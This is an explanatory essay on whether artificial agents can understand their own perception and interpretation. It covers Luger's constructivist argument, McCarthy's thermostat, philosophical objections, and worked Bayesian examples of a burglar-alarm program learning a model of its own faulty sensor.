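# Epistemological access for artificial agents: whether an agent can understand its own interactions with its environment

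## What epistemological access means

Epistemological access is an agent's ability to understand its own understanding of its world, including how it perceives and how it interprets what it perceives. The term comes from George Luger, a computer scientist who has worked on both artificial intelligence and human problem solving. In 2012 Luger described epistemology as the study of how a human agent knows itself and its world, and in particular whether science can examine the interaction between the two. For example, someone who realises that she tends to hear criticism in neutral remarks has a little epistemological access, because she has learned something about how she interprets other people rather than about the people themselves.

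The question goes back to research at Edinburgh in the 1970s. Investigators there wanted to know how their subjects understood the world, and they also had to ask how they themselves could understand that. The difficulty is clear with infants, whose concept of an object Luger went on to model on a computer. An infant who reaches for a hidden toy in the wrong place cannot explain the mistake. The investigator sees only the reach and has to interpret it using concepts that the infant may not share. Both the infant and the investigator have to interpret the signals they receive.

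Luger's 2021 book *Knowing our World* aims to explain how humans come to understand and operate in their world, using computation and artificial intelligence to explore the question. In *Review of “Knowing Our World”*, the computer scientist Daniel Schwartz extends this account to artificial agents. He finds it reasonable that Luger's account of human cognition "should apply equally to the construction of models employed by AI systems", and calls Luger remiss for not saying so. Schwartz makes the point in a few sentences and gives no argument for it. His remark supports the view that AI systems, like people, work through models that carry biases, serve a purpose and undergo revision, but he does not discuss whether such a system can understand its own model.

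### The vocabulary, with a thermostat

A thermostat is about the simplest device to which anyone has seriously ascribed beliefs. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes one that turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the set temperature, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is.

The thermostat is an agent, meaning a system that receives inputs and produces actions. Its environment is everything outside it that those actions affect, such as the furnace, the air in the room and the people there. Its only action is to send a message to the furnace. Its percept is the uninterpreted signal it receives. In most thermostats of McCarthy's day, this signal was the bend in a two-metal strip that curls as the temperature changes. Interpretation is the step from the percept to a claim about its cause, in this case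 from a bent strip to "the room is too cold".

An agent can sense its environment correctly and still misinterpret what it senses. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (McCarthy, 1983) quotes the instructions for an electric blanket, which warn that if the owner leaves the control on a window sill in a cold draught, it will "think" that the entire room is cold and overheat the bed. The sensor correctly detects that the control is cold, but the blanket treats the temperature of the sill as the temperature of the room. If the bed overheated because the thermometer was broken, the fault would instead be in the signal, which would no longer depend on temperature as the designers intended.

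A world model is an internal structure that an agent can use to predict what its environment will do. A thermostat with a world model might predict that the room will need forty minutes to reach 20 degrees, and start the furnace early. A self-model is an internal structure that an agent can use to predict its own sensing, interpreting or acting. McCarthy's thermostat has neither model, only a threshold and a switch.

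The line between agent and environment depends partly on who draws it. The upstairs of McCarthy's house overheated because a valve was stuck when a controller tried to shut off the hot water. Two other explanations had been considered: that the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" it was cold there, or that the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. An engineer who counts the valve as part of the control system will call this a fault in the agent, while one who counts only the electronics will call it a fact about the environment. This choice determines which predictions belong to the world model and which to the self-model.

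### Four abilities that are easy to run together

An agent can respond to the world, model the world, model its own sensors, and model how it interprets things. People often confuse these abilities when they say that a machine "knows what it is doing." Three cases illustrate the differences: McCarthy's thermostat, a thermostat that detects a fault in its own sensor, and a doctor who notices that she diagnoses one disease too often.

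| Ability | Plain thermostat | Thermostat that detects its own faulty sensor | Doctor who notices her habit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responding to the world | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modelling the world | No | Depends on the design | Yes |
| Modelling its own sensors | No | Depends on the design | Yes, roughly |
| Modelling its own interpreting | No | No | Yes, for one disease |

The plain thermostat's column is compatible with the beliefs McCarthy ascribed to it, because a model requires prediction and the thermostat makes none, even if we accept those beliefs in full. He ascribed three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed to it the goal that the room should be OK, and he defended all this as legitimate, "partly as a provocation" to people who thought such talk sloppy. But on his account, the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat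 is on and no introspective beliefs, so it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. The later article adds that it does not believe it is a thermostat. Even the sentence "The room is too cold" has an internal structure that, in McCarthy's words, "is a part of our language, not its".

Whether a self-checking thermostat can understand its own interactions with its environment depends on how it checks itself. In the simplest design, a circuit turns on a warning light whenever the voltage from the thermometer falls outside its normal range. The circuit only adds another threshold and switch, so the device responds to the internal signal the same way it responds to the room's temperature, without modeling anything.

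A better design would compare the thermometer's reading with the expected temperature. Suppose the furnace has been running for an hour, the room normally gains three degrees in that time, and the reading has stayed at 17. The thermostat needs a world model to expect 20. It needs a model of its sensor to infer that the thermometer may have stuck, since a stuck thermometer gives a constant reading whatever the room's temperature. Even then it cannot be sure, because a stuck valve or an open window would produce the same constant reading. If a second thermometer has risen to 20 as expected, the first is probably at fault. Without the world model, a disagreement between the two thermometers would show only that at least one was wrong.

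McCarthy wanted a temperature control system that would know more about the thermal state of the house and about "its own state of health". It would detect whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. Such a system would model its own actions as well as its sensing. But if it were placed on the window sill, it could still heat the bed all night even with every component working properly.

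The doctor makes the same kind of error as in the window-sill example. Suppose that over a winter she diagnoses pneumonia in forty patients, and X-rays later confirm it in eighteen. Her stethoscope works, her hearing is good, and she knows what pneumonia is and how doctors treat it. Her error is in how she infers pneumonia from the crackle she hears, and she has now noticed this. She has a model of one part of her own interpretation, and she can act on it. The next time she hears that crackle, she can predict that she will think of pneumonia, recall that she is right less than half the time when she does, and order an X-ray before prescribing.

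This ability isn't limited to people. A thermostat could record each time it judges the room too cold and whether its owner then overrides it. If it found that the owner reversed most of these judgments on windy nights, it could lower its confidence in them whenever it was windy. It would then be modelling how its own judgments go wrong, though only for one cause and one room. "Understanding" does seem a generous word for a single learned correction. The doctor can also ask whether her habit began with a patient she once lost, whether it extends to other lung diseases, and whether her colleagues share it. The difference between her and the thermostat seems to be one of breadth, at least if prediction is the test of understanding.

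Luger asks about perceiving as well as interpreting, so an agent that models its sensors already has some epistemological access. The larger part of that access is the doctor's ability, which most self-monitoring machines lack.

### Neighbouring ideas

In an older use in artificial intelligence, "epistemological" refers to knowledge of the outside world. McCarthy's paper *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* divides the field's work into two parts. The epistemological part covers what an observer in a given position could find out about the world, how a computer's memory can represent those findings, and which rules permit conclusions from them. The heuristic part covers searching for solutions. Luger's question is how well the observer understands its own position, representations and rules. A forecasting program that does very well on McCarthy's question may still do badly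 on Luger's, because it has an excellent model of the atmosphere but no model of how it turns a satellite signal into a claim about cloud.

One of McCarthy's distinctions does apply to an agent's model of itself. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* he calls a representation metaphysically adequate if it can express the complete facts, whether or not anyone could obtain them, and epistemologically adequate if it can express the information a subject actually has. Laplace's list of the position and velocity of every particle is metaphysically adequate, but a person with a cup of hot coffee couldn't use it to express what they know about the coffee. Similarly, a full physical description of a doctor's brain would include her habit, but she can use only a description in terms she can check, such as the eighteen X-rays.

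Epistemological access is separate from consciousness, if consciousness means having experiences. A person with a toothache has an experience but may not know how the tooth and nerve produce it. A thermostat with a model of its thermometer has a small self-model, but we needn't suppose that it feels anything. The two subjects overlap in McCarthy's account of self-consciousness, because he defines it in terms of information. According to *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, human self-consciousness involves at least facts about one's own body and about oneself as one being with beliefs among others, and the ability to observe one's own mental processes and form beliefs and wants about them. Observing one's own mental processes is close to epistemological access. McCarthy thought parts of this list would be easy to program, and expected many programs to be "partially self-conscious".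 His claim is about which facts a program can represent about itself, not whether it has experiences.

A designer's ability to explain a program does not give the program any understanding of itself. An engineer can say exactly why a thermostat switched on at 19 degrees, but only the engineer has that explanation. With larger programs, the engineer may struggle too, even with the complete listing. McCarthy gives several reasons: people usually can't observe a program's state directly at a given moment, simulating the program together with its environment may be a billion times too slow, and no finite number of simulations will yield some of the general statements one would like to make about its behaviour. He offered these as reasons for outsiders to describe programs in terms of beliefs and goals.

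They apply equally to a program that reads its own listing. McCarthy held that introspection is in principle easier for programs than for people, because a program's entire memory is open to inspection. But he wrote in 1979 that programmers did not know how to make a program "look at itself in a useful way". An operating system of the time could add up its own code every few minutes to verify that no fault had altered it, but the check gave it no information about how it interpreted anything.

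Privileged access is a way of knowing one's own states that is not open, or not equally open, to anyone else. *So You Think You Exist* gives the example of a person who can tell, in a way no one else can, that their finger hurts or that the apple on the table looks a certain way to them. Introspection is forming a judgement about one's own internal state that depends causally on that state. McCarthy defines it more loosely, as a machine coming to have beliefs about its own mental state by any means.

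The doctor example shows why the causal condition matters. Her habit of over-diagnosing pneumonia produced the diagnoses that led her to judge that she has the habit, so her judgement counts as introspection in the stricter sense. If she had instead read that doctors tend to over-diagnose pneumonia and assumed that she did too, she might have been right, but she would have believed it whether or not she had the habit. McCarthy's definition would count this second case as introspection too. The distinction matters especially for language models, which can repeat a great deal of what people have written about minds and machines.

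She has no privileged access in either case. Any colleague with the forty files could have found the habit, perhaps sooner. An agent can therefore have epistemological access without a private view of its own mind. It may come to understand its own understanding by the same indirect methods it would use on somebody else. Luger, drawing on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, holds that no other methods exist.

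### Three questions

The first question is whether an agent can model its own perception and interpretation, and how completely. The doctor does this for her judgements about one disease, but that doesn't mean she could do it for all her judgements at once, including the judgement that she has a habit, which she also reached by interpreting evidence.

An agent may also need to reason about other minds. McCarthy pointed out that a program for planning trips must ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers to work out whom to ask. Its only evidence is what they do and what they tell it. This leaves open how much an agent can know about what another mind contains from such evidence, and whether two quite different accounts of the same mind could fit the evidence equally well.

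The last question, which the Edinburgh investigators encountered, is whether the interaction between agent and world can be studied scientifically at all. Anyone who studies it is also an agent, with percepts and habits of interpretation, and cannot observe the interaction from outside the world in which it happens.

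## The argument that all access goes through models

Luger holds that an agent has to learn about its own mind indirectly because it learns about everything indirectly. In his view, a person knows a chair, a friend's mood and her own habits of judgement through models that she has built and can improve. If he is right, needing a model doesn't prevent an agent from understanding its own understanding, though this may well be harder than understanding something like the weather.

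### What Luger took from others

Much of this view is older than Luger. Rationalists such as Descartes held that mathematics gives knowledge of the world its proper form. Empiricists such as Locke and Hume held that people form their concepts only by dealing with the world. Kant combined the two by separating a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience, from a posteriori knowledge, which does. Pragmatists such as William James later argued that people form concepts for a purpose, and that a concept is good if it serves that purpose. According to Schwartz, Luger adds that an agent uses its a priori knowledge to build a framework through which it receives and interprets its experience.

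The psychologist Frederic Bartlett called such a framework a "schema". In 1932 he described English readers who retold a Native American story from memory and replaced its unfamiliar details with familiar ones, so that canoes became boats. The schema was the organised past experience that shaped their retellings. Luger uses the term for the prior structure an agent uses to organise any experience.

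Jean Piaget studied how these structures change in children. A toddler who knows dogs but has never seen a cow might call the first cow she sees a dog. She is fitting new data into an existing schema, which Piaget called assimilation. She also assimilates when she correctly recognises a poodle as a dog, so assimilation isn't always a mistake. If the cow moos and her father says "cow", she may create a separate schema for cows. Piaget called this kind of change accommodation. Equilibration is revising schemata until they fit experience again. Luger thinks that what people perceive "rarely fits precisely" into their schemata, and that they have a genetic predisposition to keep revising them.

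He also draws on Ernst von Glasersfeld, who founded radical constructivism in the 1970s. Constructivists hold that a mind builds its own structures instead of passively acquiring them, as Riegler explains in *Constructivism* (2012). Von Glasersfeld's test for such a structure was viability, meaning that it works when a person relies on it, whether or not it matches the world.

### The steps

Put in order, the argument runs:

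1. A schema organises all of an agent's experience, whether of the world or of itself.
2. An agent reaches whatever a schema organises through a model.
3. An agent's own understanding is one of the things it experiences.
4. Therefore, an agent reaches its own understanding through a model.

Luger also concludes that people's access to chairs is indirect, like their access to minds, because they need a schema to make out a chair too. People tend to think that their access to chairs is direct. He concludes that both kinds of access improve as the agent refines its models.

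Luger cites Maturana and Varela for the broadest version of the claim, that people have no direct access to anything, "including their own epistemic dialect". The phrase seems to mean the terms in which they know things. On this view, the doctor who over-diagnoses pneumonia can't find her habit just by looking inward.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects step 4 has to reject one of the premises. Philosophers have rejected each of them.

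### Does a schema organise all experience?

Prior knowledge shapes much of what people perceive. Riegler gives the example of a circle drawn in sand. On his account, people see a circle because they project an ideal circle onto the ragged line and expect the difference to be small. The psychologist Ulric Neisser held that a person without such expectations would see nothing. Riegler also borrows an example from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Followers of Aristotle who watched a weight swing on a string saw a body falling with difficulty, while Galileo saw a body that came close to repeating the same motion for ever.

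These examples are about what people see something *as*, but they don't rule out experiences that involve no schema. For Descartes, as Goldman notes in *Social Epistemology*, knowledge starts with the fact of one's own thinking, and a person must infer everything else from the contents of her mind. This reverses the everyday contrast that Luger attacks, since it makes access to thoughts direct and access to chairs indirect. Bertrand Russell later used "acquaintance" for direct awareness of this kind. He thought that someone looking at a table was acquainted with the colour it appeared to have, but not with the table itself.

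Pain is perhaps the most persuasive counterexample, since someone who shuts her finger in a door doesn't seem to need a model to find out that it hurts. A constructivist can answer that the judgement "my finger hurts" already uses the concepts of finger and pain. But a newborn presumably feels pain without having either concept. Roth makes a broader complaint in *Sublating the constructivist metaphor*, arguing that a fuller theory would add the passive and affective side of life to the constructive side.

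The objection seems right that not all access goes through models, but this only slightly weakens Luger's argument. Epistemological access concerns how an agent perceives and interprets, and a pain gives almost no information about that. A patient may vividly feel a pain in her chest and still be wrong that it comes from her heart. She also can't tell from the pain why she thought of her heart before she thought of indigestion.

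Radical enactivists instead object that skilled perception uses no model. *Radical Enactivism and Self-Knowledge* (Rolla, 2018) describes perception as a loop in which an animal's movements change what it senses, and what it senses guides its next movement. A literate adult perceives a book as something to grasp and read, while a mouse might perceive it as something to climb. On this view, neither needs an internal representation of the book. Each has know-how, which Rolla identifies with an ability to succeed reliably, so a beginner who lands a difficult somersault once by luck doesn't have it.

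Infants sometimes reach for a hidden toy in the wrong place. Piaget attributed this mistake to an immature concept of an object. The developmental psychologist Esther Thelen and her colleagues instead argued that earlier reaches to one place make the infant more likely to reach there again. Rolla lists their work among the leading examples of embodied cognition, the research programme to which radical enactivism belongs. If Thelen is right, an investigator who asks what the infant believes about objects may be asking about a schema that plays no part in the mistake.

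In the paper, Rolla assumes without argument that enactivism is correct about perception, but some skills do fit it well. A fielder can catch a high ball by running so that the ball keeps rising at a steady speed in her field of view. She doesn't have to predict where it will land, just as McCarthy's thermostat doesn't have to predict the temperature. So an agent can deal successfully with the world without a model.

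The fielder, however, may have no idea how she catches the ball, and to understand how she does it she would need a model of her own running and looking. Rolla accepts that people can sometimes turn know-how into an accurate description. He discusses a piano teacher whose arthritis is so bad that she can no longer play, and who could show her know-how only by describing in great detail how to play a piece. But he thinks it unrealistic to expect that practical knowledge can always be described this way. This leaves Luger with the narrower premise that a schema organises experience whenever an agent makes a claim about what it perceives or how it perceives it.

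### Does a model stand in the way?

Direct realists accept that several steps come between a chair and a person's knowledge of it. Light reaches her eyes, nerves carry signals, and her concept of a chair helps her recognise it. Direct realists deny that these steps make her knowledge indirect. A person who wears glasses sees the street through them, without first seeing the glasses and then inferring the street.

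The objection shows that the phrase "through a model" is ambiguous. It may mean only that a model helps to produce the knowledge, or that the agent knows the model first and infers the rest from it. Maturana's favourite comparison suggests the second, stronger meaning, because it likens the mind to a pilot flying on instruments, who knows the readings and infers from them what is outside. As Riegler reports, the pilot only manipulates relations inside the plane to get a certain sequence of readings.

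But the pilot has to see the dials. If seeing them requires another set of dials, the explanation never ends. If seeing them doesn't require another set, the pilot has direct access to the dials.

The biological evidence that Riegler collects doesn't support the stronger reading either. The cybernetician Heinz von Foerster stressed that a nerve cell's response indicates how strong a stimulus is but not what caused it. Most synapses in the primary visual cortex also don't seem to handle signals from the eyes. The brain must therefore contribute a great deal to what a person sees. A direct realist can accept all of this, because it concerns how seeing works and doesn't settle whether the person sees the chair itself.

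Luger's argument needs only the weaker reading. If prior structure helps to produce both the doctor's knowledge of a chair and her knowledge of her habit, then her knowledge of her own mind is not a special case. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that nobody has direct access to anything.

### Is self-knowledge like perception?

The premise that an agent experiences its own understanding treats self-knowledge as a kind of perception. The philosopher David Armstrong defended such a view in 1968, arguing that some causal mechanism gives people access to their mental states, and that those states exist whether or not anyone accesses them. Sydney Shoemaker replied with an argument about a man called George, which Rolla sets out at length.

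George is self-blind. He has the concept of belief and can wonder whether he believes that it is raining, but he can find out only as another person would, by watching what he says and does. If self-knowledge were like perception, George could exist, just as blind people exist, and he could be as rational as anyone else.

Suppose that people keep coming into George's house in wet raincoats, so he has good evidence that it is raining, but his own behaviour might suggest that he doesn't believe it. He would then be ready to say, "It is raining, but I do not believe that it is." G. E. Moore pointed out that such a sentence could be true but that nobody can sensibly assert it. Shoemaker argued that a rational George would see the problem and would say he believed it was raining whenever he took it to be raining. Nobody could then tell him apart from a man who knew his own beliefs. Shoemaker concluded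 that a fully rational person cannot be self-blind, and so self-knowledge cannot be like perception.

Rolla agrees with Shoemaker that self-knowledge is unlike looking at an object and noting its properties, but he thinks ordinary perception is unlike that too. On his account, people know their own minds by exercising abilities that both guide action and are guided by it. He argues that this preserves privileged access without making other people's minds inaccessible.

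Shoemaker's argument works better for beliefs than for habits of interpretation. The doctor can tell at once that she believes her patient has pneumonia, because she only has to consider whether the patient has it. She can't find out that way how much weight she gives to a crackle in the chest. Before she counted the X-rays, she was blind to her own habit without being irrational, and people are often self-blind in this sense. The premise therefore seems to hold for an agent's habits of interpretation, which matter most for epistemological access, even if it fails for the agent's current beliefs.

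Shoemaker and Rolla both write about people. A program that prints "I believe it is raining" needn't be rational in the way George is, so their arguments don't carry over to programs without further work.

### Equal access and equal reliability

Even if Luger's argument succeeds, and people know both chairs and their own minds through models, they may not know the two equally well. A newspaper report and a rumour are both second-hand, but most people would trust the newspaper report more.

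How good a model is depends largely on how often an agent gets to test it. A person who is wrong about where a chair is will find out when she sits down, whereas the doctor needed a winter and forty X-rays to find out about one habit. But the doctor is present at all of her own diagnoses, which no colleague is, so her model of herself could be better than anyone else's simply because she has more evidence to build it from. Even if Luger's argument is right, then, an agent could still have privileged access to itself in the sense of having more evidence about itself than others have.

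### What could show an agent that it misunderstands itself?

An agent can refine a model only if it can discover that the model is wrong. Riegler thinks that minds mostly work with structures they have built themselves, and only occasionally check them against signals from the senses. He compares this to a relay race, in which the runners concentrate on running except when they pass the baton.

Models of the world get plenty of these checks. *Problem solving as model refinement* (Luger, Lewis and Stern, 2002), an earlier statement of the constructivist view, includes the case of a robot that had to explore, map and use a new environment. If such a robot leaves a wall off its map, it will eventually drive into the wall, and the collision will show that the map is wrong.

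Errors in interpretation are harder to find. Suppose a robot measures distances with a laser and treats the absence of a reflection as open floor. The beam passes through a glass door, and the robot drives into the glass. The collision shows that something is wrong, but the fault could be in the map, the laser, or the rule that no reflection means open floor. If the robot only marks an obstacle at that spot, it will hit the next glass door as well. To correct the rule, it would have to notice that its collisions happen where a working laser has detected nothing. It could do that only if it already had some model of how it infers from laser readings whether the floor is open; otherwise, it would attribute every collision to the building.

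People can also explain an error signal away. Pneumonia sometimes doesn't show on an early X-ray, so the doctor could have dismissed each of her twenty-two negative results by assuming the X-ray was taken too soon. In Piaget's terms, she would have assimilated the evidence against her schema into it.

Her evidence is also incomplete, because she sent only the patients she had diagnosed with pneumonia for X-rays. If she sent home five others who had pneumonia and they recovered on their own, the forty files would not show it. She would correctly conclude that she diagnoses pneumonia too often, without learning that she also misses some cases.

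She can test her self-model more directly by predicting her own judgements. Before seeing her next ten patients, she could write down that she will think of pneumonia whenever she hears the crackle. If she then hears it in six patients and thinks of bronchitis instead in four of them, her model of how she interprets the crackle is wrong, whatever the patients turn out to have. However, writing the prediction down may change how she listens. To find out whether her diagnoses are correct, she still needs an X-ray, a colleague or some other check that doesn't depend on her own judgement.

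So agents can get error signals about their own interpreting, but they get fewer of them. Some false self-models may never produce one. A manager may believe that she hires on merit when she actually favours people who talk like her. She never sees how the candidates she rejected would have done. As long as the people she hires do well enough, she has no reason to change her mind, and her false self-model remains viable in von Glasersfeld's sense.

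"Refinement" also suggests steady progress, which constructivists disagree about. Piaget is usually read as holding that knowledge grows continuously and cumulatively, while Kuhn emphasised breaks. Von Glasersfeld sided with Kuhn, and thought the history of science clearly showed no overall linear progression. Self-knowledge could also fail to progress steadily. A person who comes to see herself as anxious rather than careful may understand some of her past mistakes better, but overlook the times when she was careful.

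### Luger's later position

The last sentence of *Knowing our World* describes Luger's stance as "an active, pragmatic, model-revising realism". The three adjectives summarise the argument that agents build their models, do so for a purpose, and revise them when they fail. He adds that probabilities are the best way to represent knowledge of the world because perceptions are like samples, so he uses Bayes' rule to give a mathematical version of the argument.

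The word "realism" is surprising here, because von Glasersfeld thought it irresponsible to talk about mental representations without adding that they could never represent reality. Piaget, however, held that to know reality is to construct systems that correspond to it "more or less adequately", and Luger seems closer to Piaget on this point. Luger is also less radical than Richard Rorty, the best-known of the neo-pragmatists, whose movement Luger discusses in his last chapter. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty (1931—2007)*, Rorty too gave up the idea of direct access to things in themselves, but treated language as a tool for coping with the environment.

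A constructivist can be a realist without contradiction. Eberle (2023), in *Concepts of Realism in Constructivist Approaches*, argues that every variant of constructivism works with at least a minimal account of what exists. He is writing about social reality, but the point seems to apply to Luger too, because an agent can revise a model in response to failure only if something other than the model can make it fail.

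The status of the argument itself is less clear. If people know everything through models, then they know *that* through a model too. Critics have made a similar charge against Maturana and Varela, asking how a biological theory of cognition could explain its own biological starting points. Riegler would avoid the problem by treating the theory as formal rather than biological. Knuuttila, in *Scientific representation, reflexivity, and the possibility of constructive realism*, argues that constructivist critics of science ran into trouble because they had constructed their own representations too. The charge means that Luger has to offer the argument as one more model, open to revision, and the term "model-revising" suggests that he would agree. It doesn't refute him, because a constructed model can be accurate.

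### Schwartz's objections

Luger bases his position on five assumptions and eight conjectures. The first assumption is that survival is the driving force of all living humans. This assumption gives models their purpose and therefore determines what counts as failure.

Schwartz objects that survival is only one driving force among several. He cites Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which starts with physical needs and rises through safety, love and esteem to self-actualisation and transcendence. He thinks the rest of Luger's position still holds, because people would build and revise models in the same way to meet any of these needs.

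An agent that refines its model of itself may not improve its access to itself, because the result depends on what it is refining the model for. A person who wants to cross a road safely needs a fairly accurate idea of how well she judges the speed of cars. But if she wants to think well of herself, a flattering idea of how well she judges people may serve her better, and she could revise her self-model until it satisfies her and end up further from the truth.

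Schwartz's complaint that Luger doesn't state the consequences for AI systems is fair, although Luger does offer a starting point. In machine learning, "inductive bias" means the assumptions an algorithm makes to generalise from a finite set of examples. A program that fits a straight line to ten measurements, for instance, assumes the relationship is linear. Luger widens the term to cover the concepts that any observer imposes on what it perceives, and Schwartz takes this to include machines as well as people. More recently, *Principles of Knowledge Construction in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Bakin, 2026) compares constructivist and realist approaches to machine-learning systems.

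Luger also holds that writing any program involves an epistemic commitment, because the programmer has to choose symbols and instructions that capture the task. Schwartz concludes that the program embodies the programmer's understanding of that part of the world. Neither point settles whether a program could come to understand the commitment it embodies. A diagnostic program might have symbols for crackles, fevers and lung diseases, but none for its own tendency to over-diagnose. It could use each X-ray to revise its estimate of how often a crackle means pneumonia, and so lose the doctor's habit of over-diagnosing without ever representing that it had that habit.

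## A Bayesian agent that models its own perception

Luger's mathematical version of his argument uses Bayes' rule, which specifies how confident an agent should be in a hypothesis given the evidence. The hypothesis can be about the world, such as whether a burglar is in the house, or about the agent's own sensors. An agent that applies the rule to both can learn from its percepts that it has been misreading them, but only if its hypotheses include that kind of error.

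### One ring of a burglar alarm

Luger's example is a burglar alarm, to which we add illustrative numbers. Suppose that burglars break into a house with probability 0.001 on any night, and that the alarm rings with probability 0.95 if they do and 0.01 if they don't. One night the alarm rings, and the agent, a program that includes the alarm's sensor, has to decide whether to call the police.

Over 100,000 nights, the house would have about 100 burglaries, and the alarm would ring for 95 of them. It would also ring on about 999 of the 99,900 nights without a burglary. So 95 of the 1,094 rings would be real, and a single ring means burglary with probability of about 8.7%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any hypothesis h and evidence E:

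p(h|E) = p(E|h) p(h) / p(E)

Here p(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence arrives, and p(h|E) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. The term p(E|h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. To get p(E), the agent adds up p(E|h)p(h) for every hypothesis it is considering. For the ring, p(E) is 0.00095 for burglary plus 0.00999 for no burglary, or 0.01094.

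Luger often leaves out p(E). His "greatest likelihood" rule is to choose the h that maximises p(E|h)p(h), and to choose again whenever E changes. Statisticians would call this the maximum a posteriori rule, because they use "likelihood" for p(E|h) alone. On likelihood alone, the program would choose burglary, since p(E|h) is 0.95 for burglary and 0.01 for no burglary. Once the priors are included, no burglary is more than ten times as probable.

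The label "naïve Bayes" can also cause confusion. *Epistemology, Access and Computational Models* (Luger, 2012) uses it for dropping p(E), but a 2016 paper by Luger and Chayan Chakrabarti uses it in the standard sense, for the assumption that pieces of evidence are independent of one another given the hypothesis. Under that assumption, the program can multiply the probabilities for separate nights.

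Dropping p(E) never changes which hypothesis scores highest, because the agent would divide every score by the same number. But p(E) is the probability that the agent's hypotheses, taken together, assigned to what happened. An agent that never calculates it can pick the best of its hypotheses without noticing that all of them are bad.

### Luger's diagnostic programs

Luger's research group in New Mexico applied this kind of reasoning to equipment faults. One system diagnosed failures in semiconductor components, and another monitored helicopter transmissions. Both programs keep a set of possible faults and update their choice among them as readings come in. For example, a slight vibration might fit a worn bearing and a loose bolt equally well until a later temperature reading makes the worn bearing more likely.

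The group wrote such models in a language called Loopy Logic. In an ordinary Bayesian network, an engineer needs a separate variable for each fact, such as "bearing 1 is worn" and "bearing 2 is worn". Chakrabarti, Rammohan and Luger (2005) explain in *A First-Order Stochastic Modeling Language for Diagnosis* that Loopy Logic has variables that range over whole classes of things, so a single rule can cover every bearing. The name comes from loopy belief propagation, a method in which neighbouring parts of a model repeatedly pass probabilities to each other. When the connections form a loop, a message can return to where it started, and the result is usually only approximate.

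According to *Diagnosis Using a First-Order Stochastic Language That Learns* (Luger, Chakrabarti and Rammohan, 2005), the helicopter software had successfully analysed data from actual rotor failures by 2005, but nobody had yet deployed it for diagnosis in flight. Diagnosis in flight would be harder because the program would have to decide whether an odd reading came from the rotor or from its sensor, whereas an analyst working from records of a failure already knows that something broke.

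The group's earlier work included control algorithms for particle accelerators. Luger and colleagues thought these programs resembled human experts in many important ways. That resemblance alone doesn't give the programs epistemological access.

### Six rings in a month

Suppose the alarm rings on six of the next 30 nights. The greatest-likelihood rule again selects "no burglary" each time. If the program instead keeps the full probabilities, it gives each ring an 8.7% chance of being real, and so a 42% chance that burglars came at least once. Neither calculation tests whether the alarm works as the program assumes.

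The program can test its model with a predictive check, which compares the model's predictions with what happens. The model gives a 72% probability of no rings in 30 nights, 24% of one ring, and only 0.4% of three or more. The probability of six or more is below one in a million. The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientists need both Bayes' rule, to estimate quantities within a model, and predictive checks, to criticise the model itself.

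The program can use this check to discover that its model has failed before it has a better hypothesis or any idea why. This is an advantage over Bayes' rule, which only compares hypotheses the agent already has.

But a check detects only the failures it looks for. A burglar alarm that has stopped working is more dangerous than one that rings too often, and this program would be slow to detect it. If the sensor's battery dies, the alarm never rings, and under the model, silence is the most likely outcome of any month. The probability of an unbroken silence would fall below 1% only after about 420 nights, or about 14 months.

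To explain the six rings, we can give the program a new hypothesis, that wind is disturbing the sensor. Suppose the prior probability of this is 0.05, and that wind would make the alarm ring on 20% of nights without a burglary. The program starts with odds of 19 to 1 against wind. Each ring multiplies the odds for wind by about 18, because a ring is about 18 times as likely if wind is disturbing the sensor. Each quiet night multiplies them by about 0.81. After six rings and 24 quiet nights, the odds are about 12,000 to 1 in favour of wind.

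When the alarm rings, the program now assigns a probability of about 0.5% to a burglary. The alarm and its signal haven't changed, but the program interprets the signal differently because it has updated its model of what causes the signal.

Multiplying across nights is valid only if the nights are independent given the wind hypothesis. Wind comes in spells, so the rings would probably cluster. A program that ignored this would overstate its odds, though in this case the evidence would probably still favor the same hypothesis.

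### What the wind hypothesis adds

The wind hypothesis gives the program a variable for its own sensing. The program can now distinguish "nobody is breaking in" from "my sensor is unreliable at the moment" and act differently in each case. In the second case, it might ask its owner to repair the sensor. This meets the definition of a self-model because the program can use the variable to predict how often its sensor will respond.

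A person, not the program, supplied the wind hypothesis, along with its prior and its false-alarm rate. A more flexible program could learn the false-alarm rate. If it began by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it would estimate about 22% after the month. It still wouldn't predict fewer rings on calm nights, because its model would include the rate of false alarms but not their cause.

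The program also has no variable for its own interpretation of the evidence. It could add one by recording each probability it assigns and what the police later find, much as the doctor did with her X-rays. Suppose it assigned burglary a probability of 8.7% after each of 200 rings. It should then expect about 17 burglaries. If there was only one, it could learn that it tends to overestimate burglary after a ring, even if it couldn't tell whether its prior or its model of the sensor was wrong.

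### When the true explanation is missing

Suppose instead that the program has no wind hypothesis but assigns a prior of 1 in 10,000 to the hypothesis that a gang of burglars breaks in on 20% of nights. The original 1% false-alarm rate still applies. The table compares the three explanations.

| Explanation | Expected rings in 30 nights | Probability of exactly six | What a ring means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
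| Alarm and burglars as originally assumed | 0.3 | Under 1 in a million | 8.7% chance of burglary |
| Wind disturbs the sensor | 6.0 | 18% | 0.5% chance of burglary |
| A gang keeps breaking in | 5.9 | 18% | 96% chance of burglary |

If the program can choose only between the original explanation and the gang, the six rings put the odds at about 23 to 1 in favour of the gang. A second month like the first would raise them to about five million to 1. The true cause is wind, so the extra evidence would make the program more confident in a false explanation.

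Bayesian inference generally behaves this way when the truth lies outside the hypothesis space. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, under fairly broad conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the true pattern of evidence. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under the truth than under the hypothesis. In this example the divergence per night is about 0.41 for the original explanation but only about 0.00002 for the gang hypothesis, which predicts the rings almost perfectly despite being wrong about their cause.

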